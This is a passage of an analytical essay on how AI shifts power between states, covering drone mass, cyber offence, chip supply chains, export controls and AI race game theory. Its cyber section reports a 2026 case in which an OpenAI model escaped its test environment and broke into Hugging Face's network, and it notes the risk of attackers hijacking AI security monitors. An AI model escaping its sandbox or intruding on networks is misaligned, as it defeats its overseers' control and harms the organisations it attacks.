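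A target count also measures destruction, not political success. Losing launchers and radars limits what a government can do for a time, but it doesn't make that government accept the attacker's terms or stop it from rebuilding. The United States bombed Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia on an enormous scale and still failed to save South Vietnam. Iran kept some ability to retaliate, and its drones struck cloud data centres. The campaign is good evidence that AI helps a strong state attack on a large scale, but the number of strikes doesn't show whether AI helps that state achieve its political aims.

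### RAND's four competitions

Neither war pitted two advanced militaries against each other. Burdette and colleagues (2026) consider such a war in their RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They examine how AI could affect four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

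They expect AI to make quantity more valuable. An article about the report, ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, gives the example of 300 advanced jets fighting 950 simpler drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone. Under the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. Numbers matter so much in this model because each extra aircraft adds fire and also gives the enemy another target.

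The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the larger force of 950 robots would cost only as much as 202 of them. AI contributes directly to this saving because an aircraft that flies itself needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile.

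The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every opponent. If geography or tactics let only a few fight at a time, strength grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square. The side with drones would then need 2,700 to match the jets, at nearly twice the jets' cost. Mass is therefore a less certain advantage than ScienceBlog implies when it says the cheaper swarm wins "every time".

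Even where the side with more weapons wins, those weapons have to be manufactured. Kempkey and colleagues read the RAND finding as favourable to industrial powers, and note that the report still sees a role for sophisticated aircraft. Fighting with large numbers of drones could help China against the United States, or a middle power with good factories against a richer neighbour. A poor state that must import its drones would gain much less.

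Weaker states have more to gain in the contest between hiding forces and finding them. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help armies hide through "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, published an article on the idea in 2019. A defender with a few real missile launchers and hundreds of cheap decoys could force a richer enemy to waste weapons or hold its fire. The RAND team also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly. But approximate methods often work well enough for a searcher in practice.

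Evidence from Ukraine also complicates the forecast. Drones and sensors there have made massing armoured vehicles for an assault likely to bring ruinous losses, partly because the enemy can see them gather. Large formations near the front currently seem easier to find than to hide, but a few launchers scattered across a country may be easier to conceal.

The RAND team favours mission command, in which senior leaders set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. It expects neither one central AI general nor swarms that make every decision themselves. AI can process information faster at every level, but a unit at the front still knows things that headquarters doesn't, especially when jamming interrupts communication. This would help armies of any size that train and trust their junior officers. It could be a problem for China. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission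 Command Could Affect a Future ...* (2026) describes a conflict between mission command, which some Chinese military researchers recommend, and Beijing's preference for central political control.

In cyber conflict, an attacker today needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. Burdette and colleagues think AI could help defenders by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. Everyone who installs the better software would benefit, but countries with large software companies and the best models would probably benefit first. The defender's AI could also become a target, because an attacker who took over an AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network it protects.

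### Does AI help weaker states attack computer networks?

Cyberattacks are a simpler test of whether AI levels power between states than weapons that need airframes, because a state that downloads a capable model already has much of the weapon. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have so rarely had the broad, lasting effects that governments expected: attackers can't confidently predict an operation's effects, they work within complicated secrecy rules, and they can't assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He considers the shortage of experts the most important limit, and expects AI agents to ease it more than the other two.

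If so, the effect on weaker states depends on how many agents each state can run. Suppose one state has 20 expert hackers and another has 2,000, and an AI agent can do an expert's work. If each state runs 10,000 agents, the stronger state's advantage falls from 100 times to about 1.2 times. If the stronger state has the compute to run 50,000 agents while the weaker one still runs 10,000, it is about five times ahead. Agents would narrow the gap in both cases, but the stronger state's advantage would come from compute rather than expert staff.

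AI agents have already made some expert skills cheap. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND gave people eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to break into computer systems set up for the test. The participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026 and simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. But nobody was defending the systems, so the test shows what a novice can do to a neglected network but not to a guarded one.

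On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

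The rise looks like levelling among the least capable attackers. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less than people. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. It judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use one of the tools, Artex.

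Strong states use the same technology. Threat Beat describes a 2025 hacking campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign and automated 80% to 90% of the work. The group used Claude Code, an American product, even though doing so risked exposure. China already has many skilled hackers, so in this case AI saved labour for a strong state rather than giving a weak one a new ability.

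The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is good at detecting unusual patterns, which defence depends on, but weak at the creativity and deception that difficult attacks require. His example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. Detection improves with more data, so Maschmeyer expects large organisations and security companies to gain most.

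Sulmeyer thinks the most serious attacks are limited by expert labour, so cheap agents should soon make them more common. If deception is the limit, as Maschmeyer argues, more agents may only add noisy attacks. The noisy attacks that the NCSC saw fit his view. However, AI's technical skill is improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

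AI may help weaker states attack others but also leave them more exposed to attack. The NCSC forecast a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. Maschmeyer similarly expects American allies with weak defences to become more vulnerable. A poor country could use an open-weight model to attack neglected systems in a rich country's hospitals or local councils, but its own ministries may run outdated software. A rich country can repair its systems faster and has more experts to respond when an attack succeeds.

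### How smaller wars spread military AI

Wars also spread military technology among weaker states and armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues study what they call non-great-power conflict, which covers every war that isn't directly between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state. They ask whether the catastrophic risk from such wars could be within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war.

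According to the paper, these wars almost certainly speed up the development and spread of military AI. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons and help one another evade sanctions. Russia uses Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine, and lessons from their use improve weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. But the paper notes that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones to such groups so far. As in Ukraine, cheap drones have had their effect before AI.

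Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that faster spread makes great-power war more likely. One of their models multiplies four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often leaders fail to defuse it. No Cold War proxy conflict led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure was often high but leaders managed it, helped by direct communication and hours to decide.

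A small loss of control over crises could raise the risk of great-power war more than a large increase in the number of smaller wars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 smaller wars occur, great powers back opposite sides in ten of them, and two of those ten create serious pressure to escalate. If leaders defuse 99% of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.02. If faster weapons and faked videos reduce the success rate to 95%, the expected number rises fivefold, to 0.1. Kempkey and colleagues also allow that AI might improve early warning and crisis management, which would lower the expected number.

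The spread of weapons could raise the danger in other ways. Leaders who see new weapons succeed in a smaller war and conclude that these weapons favour the attacker may want to strike first. Fast-acting weapons may also leave people less time to decide. But the authors point out that Ukraine's experience may show an advantage for defenders, which would make war less tempting, and that arms races don't reliably lead to war. Much of the current spending on autonomous weapons might also have happened without the example of Ukraine. The authors conclude that an increase in the risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Their ratings express how confident they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, so even a "likely" increase could be small.

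## What keeps AI power concentrated in a few states

Weaker states can now get capable models and cheap drones, but few can produce the most advanced AI or run it on a large scale. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, more than any country can easily cover. Some of these are chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can hold up everyone else.

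### Chips and their materials

The American company Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. These companies mostly design chips and pay others to make them. The main chokepoints in manufacturing are TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's circuit-printing machines. Another is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are among its leading makers.

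The main chokepoint China controls is raw materials. It has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, which chips and other electronics need, so even ore from other countries mostly passes through Chinese plants (Späth). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also identifies magnets and batteries, which robots and autonomous vehicles require, as chokepoints. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). Each country can therefore hurt the other, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

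Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead over China is therefore about seven to one, larger than the five to one that the 2025 figures for chip clusters suggested. The European Union has less than 5% of the compute. In a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, and writes that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but that many of them are less powerful.

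Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's stock. One analyst counted chips and got 2.7 million units, and another estimated workloads and got 2.8 million. Their agreement depends on the second analyst's assumption that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. If the true share is 10%, the second estimate rises to 5.6 million, and if it is 30%, the estimate falls to 1.9 million.

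### Data centres, electricity and the cost of delay

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The size of the largest sites matters more than the number of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

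That comparison comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that also shows that electricity is distributed very differently from chips. In 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours, the United States 4,300, India 1,900 and the six Gulf monarchies together just over 800. China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. It may even have too much power, since *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Carnegie China, 2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar energy. In the United States the constraint is the grid, where connecting a new power source took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s.

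To find out what attracts data-centre companies to a country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed that the owner pays from its own cash, fills the site with Nvidia's GB200 chips, initially sells each chip-hour for $10, keeps the chips 70% busy and runs the site for twelve years, after which it still has some value. They averaged across two ways of getting power, a grid connection and temporary on-site gas turbines. The American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and they used the model to estimate how much of this value various setbacks would remove.

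| Setback for the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on Taiwanese servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Higher cooling costs in a hot climate | $60 million |

Delay costs so much because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month, and money that arrives later is worth less. Land and labour matter little by comparison, because about 80% of the construction budget goes on computing equipment, which costs roughly the same everywhere.

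The model therefore ranks countries largely by how fast they build. Getting from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first, the United States second and Germany last. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth. The baseline excludes the effects of the war with Iran. If a long war added a year, raised construction costs outside computing by 20% and required expensive insurance, the UAE would fall to sixth.

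Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. They also leave out China and measure company profit rather than national power. They assume that every site can buy Nvidia chips, which in practice depends on American permission. Within those limits, the study suggests that data centres are easier to spread across countries than chipmaking. A government can speed up permits and grid connections in a few years, but nobody has built another chipmaker that matches TSMC.

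### Money and skilled people

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's GDP and about two-thirds of the world total. China's four largest internet companies have committed to spending $84 billion by 2027. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the website *US vs China*, which uses Stanford's data. This 23-to-one ratio overstates the gap because it omits public money. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014.

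Revenue may be the tighter constraint on Chinese companies. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to reinvest and less income to show lenders.

Private companies owned 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. An American president cannot command that capacity like an army. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed how the military could use the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Much of the apparent American power in AI therefore depends on agreements between the government and a few firms.

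Skilled people are less concentrated in a few countries than chips are. The United States has the most AI researchers, but Späth notes that India is not far behind, nor are the European Union and the United Kingdom combined. China produces more doctorates in science and engineering each year than the United States. The bottleneck is the small number of people who can build frontier models, and a handful of companies compete for them with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of them work in London at Google DeepMind, which is owned by an American company.

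### Military data and networks

Armed forces rarely disclose what data they hold, so there are no reliable estimates of each country's share. Recent fighting matters more than wealth for acquiring this data. Ukraine has millions of hours of drone footage. Israel's Gospel system, which draws on surveillance data, could generate around 100 targets a day in Gaza, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. Such data does not transfer perfectly, since footage of Russian trucks in Ukrainian fields is of little use for training a model to recognize ships in the Pacific.

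To use this data in battle, an army also needs secure networks that carry it from sensors to commanders and on to weapons. In tests of one such network, the Pentagon's Maven system, a targeting team of 20 people worked as fast as the 2,000-person team the United States used in Iraq in 2003. But the smaller team depended on satellites, encrypted links and databases that had taken years to make compatible, and few states own all three. Satellite communication is a common chokepoint. Ukraine's drone operations, for example, rely on Starlink, which belongs to the American company SpaceX.

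### Why compute matters after training

Two states can download the same open-weight model and still differ greatly in power, because each running copy needs a share of a chip. Models read and write text in short pieces of words called tokens. The number of agents a state can run at once equals the number of tokens all its chips can process in an hour divided by the number one agent uses in an hour.

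ChinaTalk uses a rough rate of 800,000 tokens an hour per H100-equivalent. If each agent uses 100,000 tokens an hour, one chip would support eight agents. A state that sets aside 100,000 chips could then run 800,000 agents, and a state with 5,000 could run 40,000. If an agent takes an hour to search one program for security flaws, the first state could search 2 million programs in two and a half hours, and the second would need 50 hours.

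The richer state can also repeat its searches. If one attempt has a 10% chance of finding a well-hidden flaw, 20 independent attempts together have about an 88% chance. Copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real gain would be smaller. If only 10,000 programs mattered, both states could search them all in the first hour.

The war with Iran shows how little compute some military work needs. According to Späth, use of the Pentagon's Maven system peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. At ChinaTalk's processing rate per chip, roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents could handle that. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, many middle powers could afford the chips for a similar system. Still, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called compute the "high-octane fuel" that its forces must never run out of. Large fleets of chips matter more for work that keeps improving with extra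 agents, such as hacking or scientific research.

### What American export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has also pressed the Netherlands to refuse export licences for ASML's best machines, which contain American parts.

The clearest evidence that the controls slowed China comes from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years ago. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can fit only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory. If it used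 only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

The controls explain only part of this gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also attributes the gap to the software for Chinese chips, which it describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

There is also evidence that the controls pushed China to replace foreign technology with its own. Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and its output will almost double in a year. After tighter rules halted Nvidia's official exports, Huawei became the largest source of new AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026. Since late 2025, China has required chipmakers that add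 capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. Huawei also plans to stack circuits vertically to get round SMIC's limits, though its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

China may still lack enough chips despite Huawei's larger market share. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. China's subsidies began eight years before the export controls, so the controls probably sped up a policy that China already had. Nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown if Chinese companies could still have bought Nvidia's best chips.

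China also gets chips despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. These figures exclude chips in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies are generally allowed to rent. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had yet approved for China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up.

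China's best models are only months behind America's, but China has about a seventh of America's compute. So far, export controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its AI can be.

### Why having the technology is not enough

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, from his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), also predicts who gains from an innovation, based on how much money and organisational change it requires. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich states, which can afford them. Cheap innovations that force organisations to change can hurt those already ahead, because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting. Suicide bombing cost little, for example, but well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while many newer ones did. If an innovation requires both money and reorganisation, as aircraft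 carriers did, few states adopt it and those that succeed keep their advantage for decades.

Training frontier AI models costs so much that the theory predicts a lasting lead for the United States and China. Drone warfare costs less but requires militaries to change their ranks, budgets and training, so it can help weaker forces that adapt, like Ukraine's, but not those that are rigid.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology with many uses changes the balance of power by raising productivity across many industries, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if others invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine-made, interchangeable parts through its factories. Ding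 credits America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers for this spread. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States put computers to use across more of its economy.

On this theory, a country could lead in frontier models and still lose ground to a follower with more people able to apply them. That doesn't necessarily favour China, which Ding considers better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, is more optimistic about followers. She distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI and to find uses for it, and thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies' demand for AI services is about 40% of American companies', which gives Ding's view some support, though the analyst admits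 the estimate is largely guesswork.

Horowitz and Ding both give reasons to discount raw shares of compute, but neither offers much hope to a poor state with few engineers. AI itself could weaken Ding's argument if agents can do the work of the engineers who adapt a technology to each factory. A shortage of chips would then matter more relative to a shortage of engineers. With AGI, the advantage could return to whoever owned the most compute.

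### What middle powers can do

Middle powers need an AI strategy that doesn't depend on having a company like Nvidia or OpenAI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in the national interest. This doesn't require a country to make everything at home. The paper says a country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using systems from several places.

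Sharing could include buying compute together. A group of countries can place a larger order than any member could alone and fill one big data centre instead of several small ones. As of June 2026, the European Union planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would hold about as many chips as Nvidia makes in a month. More than a year after the announcement, nobody had started building them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare host countries to oil exporters, and think that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that compute offline. Doing so would also hurt the host's own customers and scare off investors.

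Other writers advise middle powers to focus on using AI. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that Britain and Canada can't win a contest to build ever larger models, but that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, though not for some military tasks where milliseconds matter. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ding's history supports this advice for countries that have the necessary engineers.

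States can also find niches in defence. Bego points to South Korea, whose government has drawn large corporations and technology firms into arms production. The country now exports military equipment to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. One index ranks Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although the country is 29th in GDP and 97th in population. Turkey and Ukraine use their drone expertise to win partners abroad. Bego expects military spending to help civilian AI too, as it once helped Silicon Valley. But Israel, Ukraine and South Korea developed their industries under threats that countries such as Canada do not face. American investment in defence technology is also still about three times that of NATO's European members combined.

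Späth replies that almost every state outside the United States and China can choose only between forms of dependence. It can decide which layer of the technology to secure, which to give up, and to whom. Chatham House also accepts that some dependence is unavoidable. The Netherlands is the hardest case for the view that a niche can protect a state from dependence. Its chip-equipment maker, ASML, holds perhaps the best niche in the world, yet Washington still shaped whom the company could sell to.

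Hosting the industry doesn't give a state control either. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one recorded activity takes place there. Vietnam hosts four activities, but its own firms hold only one position. Liu and Turobov stress that neither hosting activities nor being home to the companies gives a government control. A data centre that Microsoft built in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run, and its models would fall behind without the company's updates.

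Suppliers can exploit some forms of dependence faster than others, however. A foreign company can end access to its online model overnight. If a state owns its chips and runs an open-weight model on them, a supplier can only withhold the next generation of chips or models. Operators replace AI servers every three to six years, so the state's capacity would decline over years. A middle power with American chips and a Chinese model would depend on both countries, but neither could shut down the system during a war just by withholding new supplies.

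## Why states keep investing in AI to gain a later advantage

The developer of the best public model currently keeps its lead for only a few months. A state can expect every lead to be short and still spend hundreds of billions of dollars, because it also has to think about the months in which a rival might be ahead.

### Fear of coming second

Suppose two states expect to build a powerful AI hacking tool. If one finishes six months later, its rival can enter its networks during those months, and it may discover years afterwards that the rival left malicious code in its power grid. Each state therefore invests to avoid coming second, even though neither expects to stay first. The fear is greater if the technology might be superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr worries that the United States or China would fear subjugation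 if it thought the other was close to building it.

States also have to guess how far a rival has got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. AI progress may be even harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even tests of AI's abilities are imprecise.

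A small chance of a large loss can justify a lot of spending. If a government sees a 10% chance that its rival is near a breakthrough that would cost the government $2 trillion, it could reasonably pay up to $200 billion to remove that danger. Nine times out of ten, the rival is not close to a breakthrough, but it still sees the $200 billion of new investment and has to interpret it.

Even a small lead looks valuable to states that believe AI speeds up AI research. If progress accelerates, a state that stays three months behind the leader still falls further behind in capability.

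Nobody knows whether research will speed up like this. Running experiments and building chip factories take time that better software can't always shorten. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. RAND analysts describe a similar disagreement about economic power. One view is that rivals will imitate and invest until an early AGI lead disappears. The other is that the leader can use its head start to keep them from ever catching up. A government that thinks the first view is more likely may still invest in AI in case the second is right.

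### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists often compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. The police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other, which can adopt the technology later, receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as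 new weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes control.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 25% and *c* is 10 (all invented numbers), the average payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's listed first.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by keeping to the baseline too. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by keeping to the baseline. Country 1 should therefore accelerate in either case. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both kept to the baseline.

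This result depends on the size of the shared danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 here, to a country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*. If *c* rises from 10 to 30, accelerating against a cautious rival gives only 50, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious prefers the 60 it gets from restraint. The dilemma then becomes a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual acceleration is also stable.

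The same thing happens if neither country expects a lasting lead. Let *c* be 10 again and raise *B* to 80, so that coming second is almost as good as coming first. Against a cautious rival, a country now gets 90 by holding back and 85 by accelerating. Against a rival that accelerates, it gets 75 by holding back and 80 by accelerating. A country should therefore accelerate whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Two countries that prefer a slow pace and expect only a small benefit from winning could still race because neither trusts the other.

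Holding back alone is so unattractive in this model because one accelerating country creates all the danger, so a country that holds back is no safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the choice could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the last example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 5 points of danger, its best response to a racing rival would be to hold back. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and that coming first is better than coming second. Chinese companies that distil American models and learn from published research show that coming second can be cheap, at least with today's AI.

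### Sabotage, wonder weapons and repeated play

Countries revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability *p* that it does not arrive. A country then earns *C* from ordinary AI progress if both hold back, or *F* if it accelerates alone. When each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable if

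(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With the payoffs in the table, the expression in square brackets equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it yields about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 10 points more. Countries therefore find it harder to hold back as AGI seems closer. They can make restraint more likely by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

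Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which they can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage. In an invented example, both countries get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they sabotage each other, but a country that sabotages a cooperating rival gets 4 and the rival gets 0.

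Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In the illustration, these weapons might raise the successful saboteur's payoff from 4 to 8 and lower the victim's from 0 to −8. Sabotage was already the better choice, but cheating on a cooperator now gains a state 5 points instead of 1, and trusting a cheat loses it 9 instead of 1. An agreement would need much stronger penalties and inspections to survive.

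Next come repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and Root finds that both make the rivalry less stable. Repetition usually helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later. It would have the opposite effect if a breakthrough in one round carried over into the next, since a victim that had fallen far behind could no longer punish anyone. The possibility of a strike gives even a cautious state a reason to act early, because waiting could cost it the whole programme. (Many such strikes would be preventive in the strict sense.)

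Only Root's last addition, risks that build up over time, favours cooperation. These risks include misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If unrestrained development carried a 2% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance over 20 years would be about 33%. Suppose this risk lowers each country's score by 2 points unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperator then yields 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating. With wonder weapons, the risk would have to lower scores by more than 5 points to have the same effect. When a government expects to gain more from winning, restraint makes sense only if the technology looks more dangerous.

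### When better information makes a race safer

Even if uncertainty drives states to race, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that telling them more about each other can make things worse as well as better. In their model, two states compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology. Each decides how much effort to shift from performance to safety. The winner then uses the technology, which either works or causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Each state prefers a safe victory by its rival to a disaster, but this preference weakens as the two become more hostile.

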